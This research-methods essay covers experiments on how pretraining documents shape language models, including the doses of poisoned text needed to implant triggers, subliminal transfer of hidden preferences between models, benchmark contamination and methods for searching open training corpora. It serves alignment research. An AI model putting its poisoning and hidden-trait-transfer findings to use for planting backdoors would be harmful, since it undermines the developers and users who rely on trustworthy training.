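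Two smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues bear on the design of a dose series. In one, they resumed training a Pythia model from three of its published checkpoints, between a quarter of the way through pretraining and almost the end. About four batches of poisoned text were enough each time, so the amount of unrelated earlier text made little difference. In the other, the model needed more poisoned documents when many were packed into the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates. Target documents should therefore be spread evenly through the run at every dose.

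These behaviours were narrow, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex ones need more data. The share of target text could also matter more for dispositions than it did here, because ordinary text may contradict a disposition but never contradicts a made-up trigger.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of added text in the training mixture was decisive for what models learned from it. They mixed made-up biographies of 320,000 people with educational web pages, trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture, and tested them on details such as birthplaces and employers. Random guessing would score 0.4%.

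| Biographies' share of the mix | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

At a share of 20%, recall was still near zero even after the researchers extended the training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The threshold was also visible in the model's loss, a continuous measure of how well it predicts the text, which suggests it was not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, as thresholds can be. Researchers running a dose series can make the same check by recording the probability of each answer as well as the answer itself.

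Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. A model reduces its loss most by storing the information most useful for prediction, and a biography is useful enough to store only if it appears often. Larger models can store rarer facts. In the experiments, the minimum frequency was roughly proportional to M^−1.15, where M is the number of parameters, while the theory predicted M^−1.28.

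This partly explains why Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant across model sizes. In their main experiments, the amount of training text rose in proportion to M, so multiplying it by the minimum frequency gives a required number of documents that falls as M^−0.15 or M^−0.28. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the number falls by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.4, which an experiment with 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss. But they also found that the documents' share of the training text mattered little within a single model size, which this calculation can't explain. One possible reason is that a single trigger takes up much less capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies.

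Capacity limits also mean that a model can recall less when the added text contains more distinct content. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on text that was 20% biographies. The model recalled 0.4% of the details when the biographies covered 2.56 million people, but 32.9% when the researchers removed half of the people and kept biographies at 20% of the text. Alignment documents usually repeat one claim many times, so this problem should affect them less. A specification with fifty separate rules would be more like the biographies, because the added text is divided among the rules.

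Thresholds change what prior exposure does to an experiment. We can give the earlier formula a threshold by raising E + D and K to the fourth power, which makes the curve S-shaped. With K = 100 and D = 50 again, the gains are:

| Prior exposure (E) | Gain without a threshold | Gain with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33A | 0.06A |
| 75 million tokens | 0.13A | 0.47A |
| 400 million tokens | 0.018A | 0.001A |

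If the effect has a threshold, the added documents have their largest effect in a model that had already trained on nearly enough text. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that 50 million tokens are sufficient, when the effect required 125 million and pretraining had supplied the other 75 million. The limit on E calculated from a large gain fails in this case too, so the 11-point result for animal compassion could have depended on earlier text about animals. A null result in a model with no prior exposure is also ambiguous, because the dose may have been too small.

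### Too much of the same text

Very high doses can also make a model worse at recalling what it was taught. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, pretrained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens of web text. To control the dose from the start, they first removed passages that contained all the words of any fact they planned to test, then inserted sentences stating each of 28,108 facts between 10 and 10,000 times.

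Recall rose with the number of repetitions, reached a peak, and then fell below the level of models that had received no insertions. Lv and colleagues fitted this with

P(F) = aF^b × exp(−cF)

where P is recall, F is the number of repetitions, and a, b and c are fitted constants unrelated to the c and A above. The peak is at F = b/c. Larger models peaked after fewer repetitions, while a larger training corpus moved the peak to a higher number. The formula can't be right at very low doses, because it gives zero recall at F = 0, and a model that guesses on their four-option test scores about 25%. Their filter also missed paraphrases, so the true starting exposure may not have been zero.

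Inserting each fact 10,000 times adds 281 million near-identical sentences, far more repetition than in a typical alignment corpus. Still, if an effect rises and then falls as the dose increases, a large dose can look ineffective. Every series therefore needs intermediate doses and the easy questions that detect general damage to the model.

Lv and colleagues also compared one wording repeated 100 times with ten wordings repeated ten times each, and found that variety helped only the smallest models. This is weaker evidence against varied documents than it seems, because they tested the fact in almost the same form as the training sentences. Berglund and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both found that variety helped when models had to act on a claim or apply it elsewhere, which is closer to what a disposition requires.

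### What a rising curve supports

If acceptance of shutdown rises steadily across six doses of target documents, with several runs at each dose, chance is an unlikely explanation. Extra training is also unlikely if every run had the same number of steps. The cause is probably something in the documents.

An effect that grows with the amount of added text may come from something other than the claim the text makes. If ordinary web text fills the rest of the mix, a larger dose also means more machine-written prose and more discussion of AI, and either could produce an equally smooth curve. Using matched control documents as the filler keeps these amounts roughly constant. It can't remove an accidental difference between the two sets, such as a calmer tone in the stories where the AI system accepts shutdown, because the amount of calm prose still increases with the number of those stories. A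 second series with independently written documents is a better test for such differences.

The curve also depends on the training that follows the documents. Baines and colleagues found that changing the mix of later fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in dose. A few contrary examples turned their model away from the charter despite 190 million tokens of documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh likewise found that the advantage of documents over question-and-answer pairs had almost disappeared after 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. A dose that looks sufficient immediately after continued pretraining may therefore be far too small after post-training, so researchers who care about the finished assistant should measure the curve after post-training.

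Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran two parallel dose series. They trained Qwen3-32B on documents describing people who use AI chatbots mainly to exploit others. These documents made up 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100% of a fixed training budget, with web text filling the rest and three runs at each dose. The smaller doses used only some of the documents, so the amount of distinct content rose with the documents' share of the budget. Some of the documents also described how AI assistants behave, which could have affected the model directly, so for the second series the researchers generated a new set that largely omitted such descriptions.

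At a dose of 1%, models in both series endorsed the claims about exploitative users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% for models trained only on web text. Descriptions of assistants therefore probably did not cause the change in belief. Machine-written text about AI was not enough to cause it either, since a model trained the same way on documents about misaligned AI systems endorsed the claims 7.8% of the time.

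Kumar and colleagues also measured behaviour, using a game in which the model starts with $10 and can send some of it to a stranger. The amount sent triples, and the stranger may return part of it. At the 1% dose, models in the first series sent $4.38 on average and those in the second sent $5.41. At 100%, they sent $3.51 and $4.88. A hundredfold increase in dose reduced the amount sent by less than a dollar in each series. The two sets of documents still led to different behaviour at doses where they had produced the same belief.

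## Repeating the experiment across model families

Kumar and colleagues ran both of their dose series on Qwen3-32B. Even smooth curves describe only that model, and its developer, Alibaba, may have trained it on something unusual that made the documents effective. A researcher can test this by repeating the whole experiment, with new target and control copies, on models from other developers.

### What agreement adds and what it leaves open

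Suppose the shutdown stories raise acceptance by 12 points in a Qwen model. Alibaba's corpus may have included a large collection of stories about obedient robots, and the new stories may only have reactivated what the model learned from them. If the new stories also raise acceptance in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, this explanation requires all four developers to have included such an unusual collection. Agreement across the models also makes it less likely that the effect depends on one model's tokenizer, architecture or training schedule.

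Agreement across model families can't rule out causes that the families share. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add the same encyclopedias, code and popular books. All four models have probably trained on plot summaries of *The Terminator* and essays about AI takeover. Prior exposures are therefore correlated across families, though outsiders can't measure how strongly. If the shutdown stories only bring out a disposition that the models already learned from this shared data, they will do so in every family, and the agreement will look like evidence that the stories can create the disposition.

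Text written by language models is another link between families. The web contains a lot of it, and some developers deliberately train on the output of other models. DeepSeek, for example, made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a Llama model on answers from its own R1 model. Such text can pass on traits unrelated to its subject matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. When one model was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, 14% of the students favoured the animal more strongly than any control student did. Their preference was typically 2.5 percentage points above that of their own control. This effect is small, and the students trained only on one teacher's numbers, so we don't know how much passes between families through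 ordinary web text.

### Random rewards and Qwen

The best-known warning against relying on one model family comes from reinforcement learning. It concerns accuracy in mathematics, so it isn't direct evidence about alignment, but it shows how easily a model's earlier training can produce a misleading result. Normally, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones and tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% before this training.

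| Which answers earned a reward | Gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Answers chosen by coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Answers with the final result in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards almost never helped and sometimes hurt performance. Two published training methods that used little or no correct feedback also consistently improved Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

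A random-reward control in Qwen would have exposed the problem even without results from another model family, because it reduces the gain attributable to correct rewards from 29.1 points to 7.7. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both using random-reward controls and testing other model families. In a continued-pretraining study, matched control documents serve the same purpose as the random rewards.

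#### A habit of writing code

Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6.

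Their explanation of how coin tosses can strengthen a habit involves clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's starting probability. If it is 20%, the algorithm stops pushing up a token that starts at 50% once it reaches 60%. A token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, so the limit never applies. Clipping therefore holds back uncommon choices more than habitual ones.

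#### Memorised answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Neither model completed any problems from a newly released benchmark.

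They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers, so that Qwen couldn't have memorised the answers. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This supports the contamination explanation, but the new problems were also of a different kind from those in MATH-500, and a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long sums.

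In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that as training with spurious rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems and worse at predicting the surrounding text. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. By scaling the activity of particular neurons in Qwen, the researchers could increase or suppress the gains on contaminated tests.

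#### Later replies

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen often improved without it. They argue that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task, and they report gains in QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B as evidence. The Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before an unclipped run became unstable. Neither model is a good test of other families, because QwQ comes from the Qwen team and, as Chen and colleagues note, the distilled Llama's base and teacher models both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated but did not make similar gains, so contamination alone may not be enough to produce them. *Mirage or Method?* likewise attributes such results to the model's existing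 ability at the task.

Other critics question the experiment itself. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards did not change performance under some training algorithms, but could raise or lower it considerably under the popular algorithms GRPO and PPO. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores in several such papers differed from official or standardised results. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it had achieved without a chat template before training.

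The most recent reply complicates the view that OLMo models don't respond to random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The average gain was 4.3 points at the end of pretraining and 26.8 points after another 5 billion tokens, at the start of midtraining, though four of the eight runs produced most of the larger gain. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Memorised answers can't explain gains on new problems, but the model may have practised similar ones, because the midtraining data were partly task-focused.

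*Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The original comparison reliably showed that a result in Qwen need not hold in other models, but it could not show which feature of Qwen was responsible.

### Subliminal learning in Pythia and OLMo

Tang and colleagues found a difference in degree between two families. To learn what in the teacher's numbers carries the preference, they recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences. They then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removes any pattern in their order. The share of the effect that survives is

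retention = (P_random − P_control) / (P_teacher − P_control)

Each P is the average probability that a student gives the favoured animal after training on the random draws, the teacher's sequences, or numbers from a model with no added preference. For dogs in Pythia-160M, retention is (45.9 − 1.1)/(73.0 − 1.1), or 62%. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, retention ranged from 40% to 92%. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters each, from a suite that varies the random seed and the training corpus, it ranged from 5% to 36%.

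This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the OLMo models are about six times as large as the Pythia ones and were trained on different text. The OLMo test also used only elephants, which were not among the four animals in the Pythia test. Tang and colleagues conclude that the role of number frequencies varies across models, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Retention also varied within a single Pythia training run. For dogs, it was 111% and 101% at two late checkpoints, then 62% at the end.

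Several runs within each family show how much results vary when the family stays the same. A gap between one Pythia and one OLMo could easily come from a different seed or checkpoint. Here the two ranges don't overlap, so the two groups of models probably do differ, whatever the cause.

### Choosing the models and the settings

The models should come from different developers. Wu et al. and Yan et al. both found that Qwen3 models had memorised mathematics benchmarks much as Qwen2.5 models had. Two Qwen models, such as those in *Model Spec Midtraining*, may therefore share the same unusual exposure. Researchers should also avoid models distilled from another family in the study.

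**Size and stage.** Comparing models of similar size, say 7 to 9 billion parameters, makes it easier to separate the effects of family from those of capability. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, and the smallest Gemma in Baines and colleagues' study did not change its behaviour. The models should also be at the same stage of training where possible, because the OLMo-2 results changed a lot within 5 billion tokens.

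Each family splits text into tokens differently, so the same stories may be 100 million tokens for Qwen and 110 million for Llama. The simplest solution is to give every model the same documents in the same order and to count the tokens with one tokenizer. The replay data and any post-training examples should also be the same for every model.

**Learning rate.** A learning rate that suits one model may barely change another, so using the same rate for every model can make the comparison unfair. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem with optimisers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into weight updates. When they trained small add-on weights, plain gradient descent transferred an animal preference at least as well as the more common AdamW. Its best learning rate was several hundred times higher, though, so testing it only at AdamW's rate would have suggested that it doesn't work.

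The researcher should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each family, using a rule written down beforehand. One rule is to train each model on the control documents at five rates and choose the highest that worsens its predictions of ordinary text by no more than 2%. This rule doesn't use the target behaviour, so it can't favour a rate for producing the hoped-for result. If the rule uses the target behaviour, the final test needs items that weren't used to choose the rate. Tang and colleagues, for instance, selected learning rates on one set of prompts and reported results on another.

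### Counting families

Shao and colleagues trained ten models from only three families (four Qwen, four Llama and two OLMo). The sample size for judging whether a result holds across developers is therefore three. Adding more sizes or random seeds within Qwen gives a better estimate of the effect in Qwen, but no evidence about developers the study left out.

The simplest analysis is a sign test. Suppose the researcher predicts that the shutdown stories will raise acceptance and tests k model families. Under the null hypothesis, each family's effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, depending on accidents of its training, and the effects are independent across families. The probability that all k effects are positive is then 1/2^k, and the probability that at least k − 1 are positive is (k + 1)/2^k.

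| Families | Probability that all effects are positive | Probability that at most one is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.109 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.035 |

It takes five families, all in agreement, to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, or eight if one disagrees. If the study didn't predict the direction, the probability of full agreement doubles, and the minimum rises to six.

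Correlated exposure weakens this test. Suppose there is a probability s that something common to all the corpora gives every family the same sign, and that otherwise the signs are independent. The probability that all k effects are positive by chance becomes

s/2 + (1 − s)/2^k

With s = 0.1 and five families, this is 0.078 instead of 0.031. Adding families cannot bring it below 0.05, because the first term doesn't shrink. Nobody knows the true value of s, so a p-value from a sign test is best read as a lower limit.

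The sign test also ignores the size of the effects. If four families show gains of 12, 9, 15 and 7 points, the mean is 10.75 and the standard deviation is 3.5. A t-test gives a one-sided probability below 0.005, whereas the sign test gives 0.063. The t-test's probability is lower because it uses the effect sizes and assumes that effects across families follow a normal distribution, which four numbers can't confirm. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about 5 to 16 points, but the 95% range for the effect in one new family is about −2 to 23 points. Someone deciding whether to use the stories in a new model needs the wider range, because four clear successes are still compatible with no effect in that model.

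### When families disagree

The first step is to check whether the results from the model families differ by more than chance. Suppose the effect is 10 points in Qwen and 4 points in Llama, each with a standard error of 4. The difference is 6 points with a standard error of 5.7, which chance could easily produce. These results therefore don't show that the stories work in Qwen and fail in Llama, even though only the Qwen effect is statistically significant.

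If the difference is too large for chance, the measurements described earlier can narrow down the reason:

| Finding in the family with little or no effect | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The base model already accepts shutdown in nearly every scenario | The test has a ceiling, so the researcher needs harder items |
| The trained model can't recall what the stories claim | It didn't learn the documents, perhaps because the learning rate or dose was too low |
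| It recalls the claims but fails easy questions in the same format | Training damaged it, or it can't handle the test |
| It recalls the claims, passes the easy questions and started mid-scale | The stories probably do affect its behaviour less |

Prior exposure is only one possible cause of the result in the last row. Running the invented-concept experiment in both families can help test this explanation. If documents about Orvantil sorting its tasks by vowels work equally well in both, a general difference in how readily the models learn from documents is less likely, and earlier text about shutdown becomes a more likely explanation.

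Documents about the crew-assignment charter raised compliance more in GLM-4.5-Air than in Gemma 3 27B, but the effect was positive in both, so a developer could expect some benefit in either. If the shutdown stories raised acceptance by 15 points in one family and lowered it by 15 in another, the average of zero would describe neither. Researchers should therefore report every family's effect alongside the average. A well-controlled result in Qwen still holds for Qwen even if it fails to replicate in Llama.

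When open-weight model families give different results, it is difficult to check whether prior exposure is the reason. For example, only Alibaba can search Qwen's training corpus, so even the evidence that Qwen trained on MATH-500 comes from the problems whose text it can complete.

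## Repeating the experiment on models with public corpora

Outsiders can search the training corpus of a fully open model. A researcher who repeats the shutdown experiment on such a model can estimate how many shutdown stories were already in its training data. The researcher can also rerun part of the training on the original data, or resume from an earlier checkpoint and change the text that came next.

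### Which models are fully open

Few developers publish enough for all of this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 language model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. All 14 fully open releases met the criteria for replicable data and access to the training code, while none of the 27 open-weight releases met either. No developer adequately reported how much a release's training data overlapped with evaluations, but anyone with the corpus can measure that.

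The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are among the best documented. For OLMo 3, Ai2 published a data pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and a data mix of about 6 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* describes the mix as the actual tokens used in training. Counts of prior exposure should come from the mix, because some documents in the pool were not used in training and others appear in the mix several times. Ai2 also released a 150-billion-token sample of the mix. If the sample is representative, 50 shutdown stories in it would suggest about 2,000 in the full mix.

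Pythia, a suite of models from 2023, comes with its data in training order and many checkpoints, as *Puro-2B* (2026) notes. But even its largest model scores no better than chance on MMLU, according to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026). Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of small models, in November 2026 to give researchers a more modern equivalent of Pythia. The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer states needed to resume training.

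*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes larger fully open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose training datasets anyone can download. The first version of Apertus was trained in a way that suppressed verbatim memorisation, so a phrase-completion probe would probably underestimate its prior exposure. Searching the corpus avoids this problem. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from every major training stage. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes six models, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, so a researcher can vary model size while holding the corpus fixed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) holds size fixed and varies the corpus by comparing two models from the LLM360 project, Amber, which trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, whose training data was oriented toward code.

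| Models | Parameters | Especially useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Up to 12 billion | Replaying data in its original order |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Restarting from one of many checkpoints |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Rerunning an official training stage |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Searching the exact training text |
| Amber and Crystal | 7 billion | Comparing two corpora at one model size |
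| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | Repeating a study on a larger model |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | Restarting between training stages |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | Comparing model sizes on one corpus |

It's worth confirming that the data are available before planning a study around them. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that K2-Horizon's promised training data were still missing a day after the model's launch in September 2026, but Xing's November report lists them as released. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a borderline case, because NVIDIA committed to publishing only the training data it has the right to redistribute. Finding a shutdown story in a partial release is good evidence of exposure, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the unpublished data contain none.

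### Searching the corpus

Infini-gram is a search engine for training corpora. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of "accepted the shutdown" are next to each other. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes a little over 40 steps for a corpus of 5 trillion tokens. Their positions in the list give the number of occurrences.

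OLMoTrace uses the same kind of index to mark long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in OLMo's training data, and it links to the documents that contain them. A researcher can also search for a distinctive phrase from each test scenario to see whether the evaluation itself is in the corpus.

Verbatim search is poor at finding themes, though it works well for test questions. A story in which an engineer unplugs a robot and it thanks her may not contain "AI", "shutdown" or "accept". Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes researchers who traced OLMo's social reasoning to its training data and found that dialogue-rich, interpersonal writing had an outsized influence. Searching for a list of phrases would not pick out such writing.

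Training on a text in one format can also affect a model's predictions of the same text in another format. When Banaei and colleagues added papers to a model's training data in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the probability of the same papers extracted from PDFs also rose, about a third as much as for the LaTeX versions. An exact search of the training data for a passage from the PDF might miss the LaTeX version.

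Two other kinds of search can find documents that don't share a phrase with the query. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and finds documents whose numbers are close to the query's. With either method, a search for shutdown stories will also return many irrelevant documents, such as ones about switching off printers, so someone has to check a random sample of the results.

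Using both methods also gives a rough estimate of how many stories they missed. Suppose BM25 found 6,000 confirmed stories and embedding search found 9,000, with 3,000 on both lists. Embedding search then found half of the stories that BM25 found. If it also found half of all the others, the corpus contains 18,000 stories, 6,000 of which neither method found. This estimate is probably too low, because stories that are easy for one method to find tend to be easy for the other.

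A public corpus can still include text of unclear origin. *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used Qwen to generate some of OLMo's mathematics data and included reasoning written by GPT-4, though the training data of both models are secret. K2-Horizon's developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Researchers can search all of this text, but the subliminal-learning experiments suggest that a model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. A search for shutdown stories would not detect such exposure.

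### Rerunning an official training stage

OLMo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in midtraining. In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues reported rerunning the whole midtraining stage with some of the text replaced. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected documents, mainly from Wikipedia, the question site StackExchange and arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. For documents meant to be new to the model, they searched its public training data for shared passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidates.
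2. They grouped documents by source and length, ranked them by how well the model already predicted them, and paired neighbours in the ranking. This produced 7,814 pairs.
3. For each pair, they flipped a coin to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
4. They started from the released checkpoint, including the state of its optimizer, and trained on Ai2's data in Ai2's order. The inserted documents replaced 0.197% of the chunks of text.
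5. They compared the result with the model that Ai2 had already trained from the same random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data.

Ai2's model is the counterfactual because its data were identical except for the replaced chunks. A document's gain is its average log-probability per token under the rerun model minus its average under Ai2's model. As in the membership test for matched pairs, the researchers subtracted the held-out document's gain from the inserted document's, then averaged the differences over all pairs. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that the search had found to be new to the model, with the chosen document in each pair inserted once.

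One exposure added 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) of log-probability per token, making a typical token about 2.2% more probable (e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022). The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

This effect is easy to detect across thousands of pairs but hard to detect in one document. In the table below, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen held-out one, so guessing gives 0.5. The next column gives the share of inserted documents the test identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of held-out ones. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data.

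| Reference model | AUC | Inserted documents identified | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (test with the highest AUC) | 0.566 | 1.6% | Not reported |
| OLMo before midtraining | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Ai2's run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Ai2's run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The tests without a reference model mostly measured how predictable a document was, and little signal remained once the researchers matched documents on predictability. A rerun with a different seed was almost as good a reference as the exact counterfactual, but outsiders can't produce one for Qwen because it has to be trained on exactly the same corpus. With a separate threshold for each source, the test with the best reference identified 52% of the short, formulaic StackExchange posts and 5.5% of the full-length arXiv papers.

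#### Repetition, timing and post-training

The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of times a paper appeared:

| Copies inserted | Effect (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 |
| 4 | 0.0802 |
| 8 | 0.1593 |
| 16 | 0.3281 |
| 32 | 0.7258 |

There was no sign of saturation, so the assumption that each further exposure matters less than the last does not hold here. But learning to predict a repeated document is a much narrower change than acquiring a disposition, and the effect of exposure on a disposition might still saturate.

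The timing results show how a final checkpoint can hide forgetting. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates initially gained 0.0843 nats per token but kept 21% of that by the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 gained 0.0217 and kept 82%, so both groups finished with a gain of about 0.018. Early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate was higher, and lost more of it because more training followed. Under another learning-rate schedule, the larger initial effect and the greater forgetting might not cancel out.

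Post-training did not erase the effect either. The researchers put both models through Ai2's full recipe of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect survived. However, the effect in individual pairs changed a lot, and the values before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32. Traces of pretraining text can evidently persist in a finished assistant, but this experiment measured only the probability of documents, not the assistant's behaviour.

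### Gains in papers left out of training

The arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 nats per token. This is more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own insertion. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066.

The likely reason is that training on some arXiv papers makes a model better at predicting others. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, where the gain was largest. Part of the gain could instead come from differences in training setup, since Ai2 used 256 GPUs and Banaei and colleagues used 16, with some different software settings.

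This makes it much harder to detect prior exposure in a model with a secret corpus. Suppose a Qwen model predicts a set of shutdown stories unusually well compared with some reference model. It may have trained on those stories, or on other science fiction. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers wouldn't help, because the difference between the two sources doesn't average out.

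The shared gain didn't reliably track how much similar text a model had trained on. The researchers inserted more tokens of edited Wikipedia pages than of ordinary ones, yet the edited pages they left out gained only 0.0044. There is no known way to convert a gain in probability into a number of earlier stories.

The same result shows why controls should be matched. An inserted arXiv paper gained about 0.0653 in total (0.0421 + 0.0232), and attributing the whole gain to its insertion would overstate that effect, 0.0232, almost threefold. Comparing a model trained on shutdown stories with the untouched base model could lead to a similar mistake, because the stories may shift the model's predictions for AI fiction in general. We don't know whether dispositions spill over as much as probabilities do.

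Researchers can apply the coin flip to their own target documents by writing pairs of similar stories, training on a randomly chosen story from each pair, and comparing the gains on the trained and held-out stories. A large gain on the held-out stories would suggest that the model had learned something general about the set, while a gain only on the trained stories would suggest that it had memorised them. This works with any open-weight model, because the researcher supplies both the stories and the untreated copy of the model.

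### Editing documents and retraining

The OLMo 2 experiment added documents to a past training run. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, instead changed documents that were already in one. Their recipe has three stages:

1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at a particular checkpoint.
2. Search the data from just before that checkpoint for documents that may have contributed to the behaviour.
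3. Edit or replace those documents, restart from the previous checkpoint with its optimizer state, and train on the changed data. Then compare the new checkpoint with the original.

The first case study concerned simple facts, such as the capital of France, that OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters had just learned. When the researchers replaced documents that mentioned both parts of a fact ("Paris" and "France"), the models answered fewer of the target questions correctly, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. Replacing every document that mentioned either part suppressed the learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Scores on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the models did not explain the lower accuracy.

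A second case study concerns something closer to a disposition. OLMo was better at working out which person a pronoun referred to when the pronoun matched a gender stereotype about that person's profession. In documents mentioning the professions, the researchers replaced pronouns that fitted the stereotype with ones that didn't. This reduced the bias at both model sizes.

For more complex questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25 and embedding search to find relevant documents, then replaced the top 1,000 for each question. The table shows the percentage of target questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly. The scores without edits are high because the researchers chose questions that the model had just learned to answer.

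| Training data | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 84.8 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Without documents found by embedding search | 57.1 | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| Without documents found by BM25 | 46.8 | 65.3 | 50.6 |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 26.9 | 27.6 | 25.0 |

Removing the BM25 results had the larger effect, but neither method brought the scores down to the baseline. The remaining knowledge may have come from documents the search missed, from earlier training, or from combining several documents. Someone who searches OLMo's corpus for shutdown stories would likewise not know what the search had missed.

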